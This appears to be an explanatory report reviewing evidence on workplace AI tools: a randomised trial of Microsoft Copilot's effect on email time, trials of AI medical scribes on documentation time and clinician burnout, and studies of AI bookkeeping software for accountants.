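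The two measures also give very different savings. Being offered Copilot cut session time by about 1.3 hours a week but reading time by only 12 minutes, so most of the fall in session time must have come from something else, such as faster replies or less frequent checking of the inbox. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot users did their email in fewer sessions. If the administrator stops glancing at her inbox while she works on the spreadsheet, her session time falls a lot although she has the same emails to deal with. She may benefit from fewer interruptions, but she has not gained all of that time for other work.

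### From the offer to the effect on users

The trial randomised who was offered Copilot, not who used it, so its most secure result is the effect of being offered a licence. In the May 2025 version, the offer reduced time spent on email by 1.29 hours a week, or 11 per cent, with a range of uncertainty from about 55 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes. A trade summary of the later version, Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, gives the reduction as 1.4 hours, or 12 per cent.

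Comparing users directly with non-users would be misleading, because people who take up a new tool may differ from those who don't. For example, they may have had more email to get rid of. Researchers can get round this by assuming that the offer changed people's email only if it led them to use Copilot. The whole difference between the groups then comes from the extra users that the offer created, which gives a simple formula:

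effect on users = effect of being offered the tool ÷ (share of users among those offered − share of users among those not offered)

Copilot saved each user close to two hours a week on email, according to the published estimate, which accounts for workers in the control group who got licences anyway. For example, if 100 workers are offered Copilot and 100 are not, the first group might spend 140 fewer hours a week on email in total than the second. If 80 people in the first group and ten in the second use Copilot, the offer creates 70 extra users, and each saves 140 ÷ 70, or two hours. If nobody in the second group used it, the saving would be 140 ÷ 80, or 1.75 hours per user. The figure of ten is inferred from the rounded results.

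### Why the main figure went from 3 hours to 3.6 and then to 2

Dillon and colleagues have published three different estimates of the time users saved. Microsoft's web page for the paper still shows the April 2025 figures, and copies of the May version are also circulating.

| Version | Effect of being offered Copilot | Who counted as a user | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.4 hours | Workers who used the tool | 3 hours (25%) |
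| May 2025 | 1.3 hours | Those who used it in at least half of the weeks | 3.6 hours (31%) |
| November 2025 | 1.4 hours | The 80% of workers offered it who used it, in the second half of the trial | 2 hours (17%) |

The effect of being offered Copilot barely changed between versions, but the estimate for users changed because the number of people counted as users did. Dividing the second column by the fourth gives the number of extra users that each version implies per 100 workers offered Copilot: about 47 in April, 36 in May and 70 in November. When a similar total saving is divided among fewer users, the saving per user is larger.

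The May estimate is hard to interpret because of its strict definition of a user. Over 90 per cent of the workers offered Copilot tried it at least once, so more than half of those offered it used it without counting as users. The formula assumes that these lighter users saved no time. Suppose 55 of every 100 workers were light users and saved an hour each. They would account for 55 of the 129 hours saved, and the 36 regular users would have saved about two hours each instead of 3.6.

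The November definition largely avoids this problem, because it leaves out few people who used the tool. It also covers only the second half of the trial, after some firms' introductory training and the first few weeks of trying the tool. In the May version, weekly use peaked at 55 per cent of workers when they first got their licences and settled at about 37 per cent in the last two months. Email time fell in the first month and stayed lower throughout, so the saving was not just due to early enthusiasm.

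The 1.4-hour figure is the relevant one for an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone, since some staff will not use them. Two hours is a better guide for a worker who expects to use the tool. The trial is not good evidence that a typical user would save 3.6 hours.

### What changed in the working week

In the May version, workers replied to between 13 and 14 email conversations a week and took about as long to reply with or without Copilot. Those with Copilot opened about seven fewer emails a week, out of 158, which Dillon and colleagues attribute to Copilot's summaries.

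An earlier companion paper by Dillon and colleagues found that workers offered Copilot replied to emails 18 minutes (4 per cent) sooner on average. That paper timed replies from when the worker started reading the email, while the later one timed them from when the email arrived. The later paper's margins of error also allow for similarities among workers at the same firm, which usually makes the margins wider and more realistic. A small gain in reply speed is therefore possible but not well established.

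The companion paper compares managers with other staff at the firms that provided job titles. Managers with Copilot opened about ten fewer emails a week but replied no faster. Other staff opened about five fewer, spent about 5 per cent less time on each, and replied 44 minutes sooner. A summary may be enough for a manager who only needs to follow a discussion, while someone who has to act on an email still needs to read it. Both groups are small, though, and the fall in total reading time was not statistically significant in either.

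Some of the time saved was outside working hours. Dillon and colleagues defined each person's working day as the eight hours in which they were most active in the month before the trial. Workers spent 2.2 hours a week on email outside those hours, and being offered Copilot cut this by 0.3 hours (18 minutes). This modest effect is the trial's most direct evidence on job quality. The measure covers only email, so a worker who stopped answering messages at night but stayed up to finish a report would appear better off.

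The rest of the reduction was during the working day. Dillon and colleagues also measured "concentration time", defined as working-day stretches of at least half an hour with no email. It rose by 1.4 hours a week, from 26.2 hours. Email during the working day fell by only about one hour, so some of the rise came from short gaps between emails merging into stretches long enough to count. The term is slightly misleading, because a meeting or lunch break counts as concentration time if the worker doesn't open any email.

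#### Documents

Evidence on writing is weaker, because most participants rarely used Word. Dillon and colleagues limited this part of the analysis to 2,525 workers who used it regularly, and even they finished fewer than one document a week on which they were the main editor. The logs show when a document was begun and when 90 per cent of its edits were done. The time between the two includes nights, weekends and days when nobody worked on it, so finishing a document a day sooner does not mean saving a day's work.

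Documents with several authors took 12 days on average. Workers offered Copilot finished them about 1.7 days sooner, and the May estimate for regular users is three days, or 25 per cent. Documents with one author took just as long as before. If Copilot saved time mainly by drafting, one would expect the larger saving on these, since a single author has the most drafting to do. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may have felt more comfortable using it to keep up with colleagues' edits than to draft text.

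The companion paper's abstract reported that Copilot users finished documents 12 per cent faster. Average completion time fell mainly because workers produced more documents that they finished quickly, while the number that took over a week stayed the same. An average can fall this way even if no one finishes a given document sooner. In the larger sample, the overall reduction was about 3 per cent and was not statistically clear.

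#### The amount and mix of work

In the May version, workers offered Copilot showed no clear increase in time spent in Word or documents finished. The companion paper had found small increases, such as 5 per cent more Word documents with the worker as main editor, but the starting number was so low that this came to about one extra document a year.

Studies without random assignment can give a different impression. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) used Microsoft 365 logs from several large international companies and found that people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks carried out 21.2 per cent more actions in programs such as Word and 7.1 per cent more in communication programs. However, some of them may have turned to AI because they were getting busier, and more actions in Word do not necessarily mean more finished documents.

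### Why meetings stayed the same length

Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, but it did not measurably reduce their time in meetings. The average was 5.2 hours a week, and workers offered Copilot spent about five minutes more, which is within the margin of error. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than about a minute a week, at least among firms that held their video meetings in Teams. Dillon and colleagues excluded ten firms that mostly used other software. The only sign of a change in behaviour was that people joined late or left early slightly more often, presumably because they could read a summary afterwards.

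Dillon and colleagues think people changed the habits they could change alone, such as how they read email. Shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone in it to agree, and taking on more reports requires a manager to reassign them. During the trial, the typical worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it.

Dillon and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation based on demand, that people may do more of an activity when a tool makes it more useful. If summaries make meetings more productive, for example, a team might move some of its brainstorming into them and use up the time it had saved, leaving total meeting time unchanged. The researchers looked for signs of this in the kinds of meetings people attended and found very few. Attendance at large meetings rose a little, but mostly in the first month, which suggests that these were Copilot training sessions.

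If coordination is the obstacle, workers whose colleagues also have Copilot should change their work habits more. Dillon and colleagues split participants into two halves by the share of their close colleagues who had licences, and found no statistically clear difference between the halves. Email time fell by 1.4 hours in the half with more licensed colleagues and by 1.2 hours in the other, and meeting time did not clearly change in either. But this was a weak test, because even in the half with more licensed colleagues, only 37 per cent of close colleagues had Copilot on average. Copilot users used it relatively more for email at firms where few people used it, and relatively more in Teams at firms where many did. This indirectly supports the idea that AI in meetings is more useful when a whole group has it, though these firms may differ in other ways.

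The finding that tasks did not change therefore applies to people who got the tool more or less on their own, for six months, in jobs their employers had not redesigned. A better test would give Copilot to whole teams or departments chosen at random and let them reorganise their work.

### Large differences between firms

The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 41 per cent of weeks, counting any week in which they opened it at least once. One in ten never used it, and 1.6 per cent used it every week. Average use ranged across firms from 6 to 75 per cent of weeks.

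Dillon and colleagues found that a worker's firm explained 26 per cent of the variation between workers in use of the assistant. Earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12 per cent, and industry less than 5 per cent. Use varied surprisingly widely between firms, given that all of them had volunteered for the trial and had an interest in the product. Dillon and colleagues suspect that differences in training and management are the cause, but had no data on either.

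The average result may not apply to a particular workplace, because a firm where few people open the tool will save little time, whatever the effect on those who use it. The firms in the trial were also early adopters, and some may have picked keen employees, which could have raised the average. But according to the companion paper, most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial because half of the participants would get no licence. Those workers may have had the most to gain, so excluding them could have lowered the average.

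### Quality, satisfaction and output

To protect privacy, Microsoft did not give the researchers the content of emails, documents or meetings. They could count replies but not tell whether the replies were accurate, polite or useful. If Copilot's summaries left out an important request, the researchers would see only that the worker had spent less time on email. Lijo's warning that saving time can pass mistakes on to someone else applies here, since nobody measured errors or the time colleagues spent correcting them.

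It is also unclear how people used most of the time they saved. The trial found evidence of a small reduction in evening and weekend email, but no clear increase in documents or replies. Most of the saved time went into parts of the day without email, when people may have been doing better work, talking to customers, using non-Microsoft programs, or resting. Dillon and colleagues therefore had no clear measure of productivity.

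These papers also did not report how workers felt, and the logs contain no measure of strain, boredom or meaning. Less evening email and fewer interruptions should make a job more pleasant, but experiments by Wu and colleagues on writing without AI after writing with it suggest that people can enjoy the remaining work less.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its marketing team recruited the firms, and three of the four researchers worked for the company at the time. They disclosed in the Dillon and colleagues working paper that Microsoft reviewed the text for privacy concerns but that they had full discretion over the results. Several features of the study make bias less likely. Licences were allocated by lottery, the outcomes came from logs instead of opinions, and the researchers reported that the most popular use of the product had no visible effect on meeting time. The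 November revision also replaced the largest estimate with a smaller one. A company can still influence a study by choosing what to measure, and time spent on email is a favourable measure for a product that summarises email.

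## Trials of AI note-taking for doctors

AI scribes listen to a clinician talking with a patient and draft the written record of the visit. Studies of these tools have measured both time and strain, whereas Microsoft's researchers could time people's email but had no measure of how those people felt about their jobs. In randomised trials, AI scribes saved between almost no time and about twenty minutes a day, yet clinicians who had them reported noticeably less exhaustion.

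### Why clinical notes are a good test

American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). Epic, a widely used electronic record system, automatically logs how long each clinician spends writing notes, how long they spend in the record altogether, and how much of that falls outside scheduled hours.

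Burnout affects nearly half of American doctors, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Researchers have standard questionnaires for measuring burnout, and some hospitals already used them in routine staff surveys before AI scribes arrived.

*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* describes how an AI scribe worked in a 2024 pilot at the University of Chicago. With the patient's consent, the clinician recorded the appointment with an app on a personal device, and the software turned the conversation into a draft note. After the visit, the clinician could read the draft, correct it and move it into the patient's record. The clinician then signed the note and was responsible for its contents.

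### Two scribes at UCLA

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues tested AI scribes with 238 doctors in 14 specialties at UCLA Health, a large health system in California. They randomly assigned a third of the doctors to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot and another third to use Nabla, while the rest wrote notes as usual. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025.

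The average time doctors with Nabla spent writing each note fell by 41 seconds during the trial, from 4 minutes 30 seconds. The control group's time fell too, by 18 seconds, so Nabla accounts for only about 23 seconds of the improvement. Lukac and colleagues estimate the reduction relative to the control group at 9.5 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 17.2 per cent. The reduction with DAX was 1.7 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

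These effects are for all doctors offered a scribe, whether or not they used it. Doctors used DAX in 33.5 per cent of their visits and Nabla in 29.5 per cent, and about 15 per cent of those given a scribe never used it, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). If the whole saving came from visits with the scribe, Nabla saved about 78 seconds (23 seconds ÷ 0.295) on each of those notes. Microsoft had advertised that DAX saved an average of five minutes per visit, which is more than these doctors spent on an average note before the trial.

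Doctors also answered questionnaires about burnout and workload. The table compares each group with the control group.

| Measure | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing each note | No clear change | 9.5% less |
| Burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | 2.83 higher | 2.69 higher |
| Task load (0 to 400) | 39.9 lower | 31.7 lower (borderline) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | 0.32 lower | 0.23 lower (borderline) |

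Doctors who used DAX saved no measurable time but reported at least as much relief as doctors who used Nabla. If relief came only from saving time, the Nabla group should have reported more of it. The questionnaire results were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm them.

### A staggered trial in Wisconsin

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of 66 clinicians at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. *NEJM AI* published the results in 2025. Most of the participants were doctors, and the others were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They used an AI scribe made by Abridge, which did not fund the trial.

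The researchers randomly divided the clinicians into three waves, which started using the scribe six weeks apart. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design.

| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (22 people) | Usual notes | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 2 (21 people) | Usual notes | Usual notes | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 3 (23 people) | Usual notes | Usual notes | Usual notes | Scribe |

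In weeks 7 to 12, the researchers could compare wave 1 with the two waves still waiting, and each clinician's answers with their own earlier ones. Volunteers also had less reason to drop out because everyone would eventually get the tool. The rollout that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied was also staggered, but not random.

More clinicians have the scribe as the trial goes on, so if clinics became quieter towards the end, that could look like an effect of the scribe. Afshar and Baumann adjusted for the six-week period in which each answer was given. This works while some clinicians are still waiting for the scribe, but none were still waiting in the last six weeks.

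Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with a range of uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.62. The share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 per cent. Professional fulfilment, which covers satisfaction and meaning at work, rose by 0.14 points, but Afshar and Baumann did not count this as statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4 per cent of the time if the scribe had no effect. Many researchers accept anything below 0.05, but this trial had two main outcomes, so they set the threshold for each at 0.025 to limit the chance of a false positive.

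Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. They saved more time than the UCLA doctors, perhaps because they used the scribe much more, typically for about 70 per cent of notes. Work outside normal hours seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but without the top 3 per cent of observations, the reduction was about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant.

### Minutes and visits at five health systems

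The largest study followed clinicians for longer but did not randomise them. Rotenstein and colleagues analysed records for 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems from June 2023 to August 2025. They used difference-in-differences to compare the 1,809 who got access to an AI scribe with the 6,772 who did not.

At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who did may have differed from their colleagues. Before the scribes arrived, the time the two groups spent on records had moved roughly in parallel, which makes the comparison more credible, but some clinicians may still have signed up just as they were reorganising their work in other ways.

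The table gives the estimated changes. Times are in minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient appointments.

| Outcome | Everyone given a scribe | Used it in at least half of visits | Used it less, or use unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on documentation | 16.0 less | 27.3 less | 9.8 less |
| All time in the record system | 13.4 less | 21.3 less | 9.1 less |
| Record work outside scheduled hours | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
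| Visits per week | 0.49 more | 1.02 more | No clear change |

On average, documentation time fell by 10 per cent and total time in the record by 3 per cent. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used some of the time saved on notes for other record work, such as checking notes for accuracy and answering patients' messages.

Only 32 per cent of the clinicians given a scribe used it in at least half of their visits. The others might not save the same 27 minutes if they used it more. The frequent users had more time to save, because before they got the scribe they spent about 7.9 hours in the record per eight scheduled hours, compared with 7.1 for the others. Clinicians who got poor notes from the scribe also presumably used it less. Savings varied by job too. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants spent 39 fewer minutes in the record, while surgical specialists had no clear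 reduction.

The extra half visit a week is a relative gain, since visits fell in both groups over the period, from 28.2 to 26.8 a week among clinicians with a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that the scribe brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician. Part of that may come from more thorough billing rather than more care, a possibility UCSF also raises about its own study of scribes and revenue. In Wisconsin, professional coders judged that diagnosis codes matched the notes better when AI had drafted them.

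Other studies found much larger savings. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut documentation time by 69 per cent in simulated primary care visits. The simulation compared visits with a scribe against visits without one, whereas in real clinics doctors don't use the scribe for many visits. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours charting fell by up to 16.6 per cent at Jefferson Health, a health system in Philadelphia. That is the best result in the study, so it is not comparable with the averages above.

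### Less exhaustion without much time saved

Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-system study, said that its time savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout", according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Her study did not measure burnout, so she was comparing it with other research. But the UCLA trial and a trial at Duke University each found the same mismatch between time savings and burnout within a single group of doctors. In the Duke trial, reported in *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two scribes one after the other. Burnout scores fell with both, while after-hours work barely changed. The trial had no group without a scribe, so it shows only that the two products did about equally well on burnout.

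#### Mental load and attention to the patient

Without a scribe, a doctor has to simultaneously listen, think about the diagnosis and remember or type what the patient is saying. In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians said that the scribe reduced this multitasking. One, who had been writing notes at night after putting a child to bed, found it helpful to edit a draft instead of writing the whole note. Editing a draft can be less tiring than writing a note, even if it takes nearly as long.

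Work that takes less effort can also seem quicker than it is. In a Stanford study of AI-written hospital discharge summaries, reported by TechTarget, nearly a third of clinicians thought they were saving more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the main benefit was "cognitive offloading", meaning the AI took over some of the mental effort. However, only ten doctors answered the burnout questions, and two of them had worse scores afterwards.

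Scribes may also let doctors pay more attention to their patients. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), trained observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore, with and without a scribe. With the scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation and the share of time with eye contact rose from 70 to 77 per cent, but consultations were no shorter. Of 39 patients surveyed, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. Gans's focus mechanism predicts this increase in attention. The evidence is modest because the study included only nine clinicians, who already had experience with the tool and knew they were being observed.

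Some clinicians may also lose insights about their patients. One said in an interview that writing a note sometimes brought an insight that had not come up during the visit. The scribe trials did not test for this loss, or for the drop in enjoyment that Wu and colleagues found when people went back to working without AI.

#### Expectation effects and volunteers

Doctors always know whether they have an AI scribe, so trials can't blind them the way a placebo can blind patients in a drug trial. Nobody was blinded in UCLA Health's follow-up study, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), according to its registration. Doctors who hoped for relief might therefore rate their jobs higher if they get the tool and lower if they don't. This would affect questionnaires far more than time logs.

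Another UCLA trial, in early 2026, tested an AI tool that summarises a patient's existing records, according to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026). The trial had 284 clinicians, and UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* specifies that half of them would get the tool for 90 days. Those clinicians interacted with only 14 per cent of the 74,474 summaries it produced, or roughly one per clinician per working day. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting session, and 57 per cent of users had concerns about its accuracy or limitations.

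Yet work exhaustion fell by 0.24 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.27 for the two scribes combined in the earlier trial. Task load fell by 27 points out of 400, compared with 36. A tool that doctors mostly ignored seems unlikely to bring nearly as much relief as one that wrote their notes. Doctors may have read some summaries without clicking on them, or found it reassuring to have them available. But it seems at least as likely that people report a little less strain when a trial gives them a new tool, whatever the tool does. If so, part of the benefit reported for scribes also comes from being given a new tool.

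The Wisconsin results are harder to explain this way. Exhaustion fell more there, and the reduction did not fade as clinicians got used to the scribe, which some of them had for 18 weeks. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the extra enjoyment from using ChatGPT had gone within two weeks. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin clinicians interviewed afterwards said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away. However, all ten used it for most of their visits, so they were probably among its keenest users.

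Enthusiasm also affects who takes part. UCLA recruited its doctors through managers' referrals and department-wide emails, according to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper. Wisconsin accepted only clinicians willing to use the technology. Randomising volunteers gives a fair estimate of the effect on them, but colleagues who never wanted a scribe might benefit less.

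Some of the largest reported improvements come from studies without a control group, which can't show how much of the change the scribe caused. At Mass General Brigham, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 50.6 to 29.4 per cent after 42 days with an AI scribe, according to epocrates' *Use of ambient AI scribes linked to reduced clinician burnout, improved well-being* (2025). *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports a fall from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent in 30 days among 263 clinicians at six health systems. Some of these clinicians would have felt better anyway, because people often volunteer for help when they are at their worst. Clinicians who disliked the scribe may also have been less likely to answer the second survey.

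*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that includes 13 studies of scribes, found results so varied that a new study could plausibly find no effect on burnout. Overall, the evidence suggests that scribes relieve some strain, mainly by making visits less demanding, and that the questionnaires overstate how much. Future trials could give the control group a different new tool, so that both groups have the excitement of getting one, or track resignations and sick leave, which do not depend on survey answers.

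### Errors and the time spent checking

UCLA doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. UCLA Health says the most common were missing information and wrong pronouns, and that the trial had one mild patient safety event. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products, all of which left something out.

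Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe used in Dutch that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or plant care. Other errors look like ordinary medical text. After a patient talked about having had cancer, the same scribe once added advice to continue chemotherapy to the cardiologist's note.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found that 1.47 per cent of the sentences had no basis in the original conversation, and that 44 per cent of these could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If errors were spread at random, nearly half of forty-sentence notes would contain an invented sentence, and more than a fifth would contain a serious one. These rates come from experimental set-ups,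 and current products may do better. At the rates found, a doctor still has to read every note, including the many with no errors.

The record system counts time spent correcting a draft as time spent on the note, so the time savings in these studies already account for most of the checking. However, the system may not record corrections that doctors make in the scribe's own app. It also leaves out the extra time colleagues spend reading long notes. *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (2025) found that doctors with a scribe spent less time writing but produced longer notes.

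Lijo's warning about careless checking also applies to AI scribes, but the Wisconsin trial measured note quality. Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, reports that a sample of 7,966 AI-generated notes scored an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, judged against visit transcripts. Without equivalent scores for notes doctors wrote themselves, it is unclear whether the scribe made the records better or worse.

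### How far the results carry over to other jobs

Clinical notes suit AI unusually well because most of what the note needs comes up in the conversation, the person checking the draft was in the room, and somebody has to write the note anyway. Social workers, solicitors and financial advisers write up client meetings in similar conditions, so AI scribes might help them too. But at many office meetings nobody takes full minutes, so an automatic summary adds a document without removing a task.

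Doctors were also under a lot of strain to begin with, and none of the five health systems in Rotenstein and colleagues' study required them to see more patients in return for a scribe. An employer that raised its targets when it introduced the tool could easily cancel the benefit. Civil servants with less draining paperwork have also reported being more satisfied when using AI assistants, but the evaluations of their use lack the randomised comparisons available in medicine.

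Since UW Health introduced the AI scribe, the number of its clinicians with a virtual scribe has fallen from 250 to 35, and the cost of virtual scribes has fallen by $4.4 million. Virtual scribes are usually people whose whole job is to listen to visits remotely and type up the notes. The trial's questionnaires on exhaustion and fulfilment went only to the clinicians, not to the scribes.

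## Accounting records after data entry is automated

Like clinical notes, bookkeeping has to get done whether or not AI helps. It also leaves a dated entry in a company's ledger for every transaction, so researchers can study the records as well as ask accountants about their work. Working with a business that sells AI accounting software, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies for *Human + AI in Accounting*. These figures come from the 2025 working paper, and the *Journal of Accounting Research* published the study in 2026.

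Accountants who used AI reported supporting more clients and spending less of their week on data entry. Companies that used it closed their monthly books about a week sooner. Most of these accountants and companies chose to use AI, though, so this evidence is weaker than that from the randomised trials.

### How the software files a transaction

Bookkeepers assign every payment to a category, called an account, such as rent or software subscriptions. These accounts make up the general ledger. At the end of each month, an accountant checks the ledger against bank statements (reconciliation), adds costs the company has incurred but not yet paid (accruals), and closes the books.

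Before generative AI, many companies automated parts of this work with robotic process automation, in which software robots copy data between systems by fixed rules. CFO Dive mentions data entry and reconciliation as common uses. A robot can copy the number and total from an invoice into the ledger and file every payment to one electricity supplier under utilities. If the supplier changes its invoice layout, the rules no longer fit and a person has to step in. The effect of these robots on jobs is hard to isolate. Autor and Thompson's figures show that the number of accounting clerks fell while their pay rose, but they cover 1980 to 2018 and combine the effects of robots, spreadsheets and accounting packages.

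AI software can also classify payments that no written rule covers. *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie's earlier summary of the project, describes a product that classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts. Suppose a company pays $1,200 to a hardware shop. The software reads the line on the bank statement, and the receipt if there is one, and picks the most likely account, perhaps repairs. It then attaches a confidence score, its own estimate of how likely that choice is to be right.

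Products differ in how they handle an entry after the software gives it a confidence score. Digits' *What Is Continuous Close?*, a page by a company that sells accounting software, describes one common arrangement, in which high-scoring entries go straight into the ledger and low-scoring ones join a queue for a person to decide. The accountants in Choi and Xie's study could see the scores and overrule the software.

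Results for a different system, a classifier of small companies' bank transactions, show why this sorting helps. *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that the classifier chose the right category 73.5 per cent of the time overall and 88.6 per cent of the time for the half of transactions where it was most confident, which implies only about 58 per cent for the other half. If an accountant checked that other half and corrected every mistake, about 94 per cent of all entries would be right, for half the effort of checking everything. The remaining mistakes would all be in the unchecked half.

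The correct category was among the classifier's top two suggestions 89.6 per cent of the time, so the accountant could often just choose between them.

How useful confidence scores are for choosing which entries to review depends on how well they match the software's real accuracy. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), a system that extracted figures from statements for auditors reported an average confidence of 0.78, although nearly all the fields the researchers checked were correct. A firm that reviewed everything scoring below 0.8 would waste time on correct figures. Scores that are too high are more dangerous, because wrong entries then go unreviewed. A firm can test the scores by comparing them with accountants' corrections, but only if someone also checks a sample of the entries that weren't flagged for review.

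### What accountants reported

Choi and Xie surveyed accountants in November 2024 and March 2025. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, notes that nearly all used the partner company's software, so they do not represent accountants in general. Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting* reports that 38 per cent had made AI part of their work, up from 23 per cent a year earlier. They used it mostly for routine work. According to Trullion, another software company, 44 per cent used it for data entry but only 15 per cent for advising clients.

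The table separates what accountants said from what the companies' records showed.

| Evidence | Outcome | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Survey | Billable hours | 21% more |
| Survey | Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower |
| Company records | Number of different accounts in use | 12% more |
| Company records | Time taken to close the month's books | 7.5 days less |

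*Accountants are benefitting from AI* (CFO Brew, 2025) reports no significant difference in the number of unique clients. This suggests that the 55 per cent increase came from accountants with AI dealing with more of their existing clients in any given week. For example, an accountant with twenty clients might work for fourteen of them in a week instead of nine.

The time freed from data entry explains little of that difference. The 8.5 points equal about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and an accountant who spent all of that on extra clients, at the usual rate, could support only about 9 per cent more. The rest would have to come from faster work on other tasks, longer hours, less time for each client, or differences between the accountants from before they used AI. The billable hours suggest that less time for each client is part of the explanation, since 21 per cent more hours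 spread over 55 per cent more clients is about 22 per cent less time for each.

Data entry's share of the working week fell by 8.5 percentage points, which some summaries misreport as an 8.5 per cent cut in data entry. For someone who enters data for ten hours of a 40-hour week, an 8.5 per cent cut would save only 51 minutes, while a fall of 8.5 percentage points would save 3.4 hours if the week stayed the same length. The share can also fall because the week gets longer. Ten hours of data entry is 25 per cent of a 40-hour week but 21 per cent of a 48-hour week. Accountants with AI did bill more hours, so longer weeks might explain some of the difference, though probably not all of it.

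Accountants who used AI spent more of their time on client communication and quality assurance. Dillon and colleagues looked for a similar shift in tasks in their trial of Microsoft's assistant and did not find one. One reason may be that accounting software takes over a distinct task, whereas Microsoft's assistant helped a little with many. The extra quality assurance is not necessarily better work, since some of it may be checking the AI's entries. One respondent said that AI reduced routine work but needed "constant review and validation". Gaetano (2026) reports the same problem in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*.

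Another survey, by the Scottish accountancy institute ICAS, found much less change. Scottish Financial Review's *Gen AI will make mistakes, say 72% of accountants* (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of respondents saw a substantial increase in their work rate. The most common use, at 53 per cent, was writing emails and editing text, so these accountants may have gained less partly because they used general tools rather than software connected to the ledger.

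Choi and Xie's survey mainly covers accountants' expectations about job quality. Most thought AI would make them more satisfied with their jobs, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, but 62 per cent worried about errors and, as Trullion reports, 37 per cent about job security.

### What the ledgers show

The companies' records do not depend on accountants' memories or estimates, but neither of the two measures tracks productivity or accuracy directly.

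The 12 per cent increase in detail means that accountants sorted transactions into more accounts. A company that used to record software, postage and stationery together as office costs might now separate them, which helps a manager see where money goes. But the number of accounts used would also rise if the accounting software mistakenly split similar purchases among several accounts. Choi and Xie treat the extra detail as a sign of better reporting, and it may well be, but it does not show that more entries were correct.

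The faster close is measured in calendar days, not hours of work. Accountants took about 21.6 days after month-end to close the books (7.6 days beyond the first two weeks), so finishing 7.5 days sooner cuts the total to about 14.1. The company's managers and lenders wait about a third less time. Accountants may save much less working time, because they spend most of those days waiting for documents or working for other clients. If software files transactions throughout the month, less work piles up at the end. Digits calls this a continuous close, in which only review and sign-off remain at month-end.

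#### Companies that chose AI

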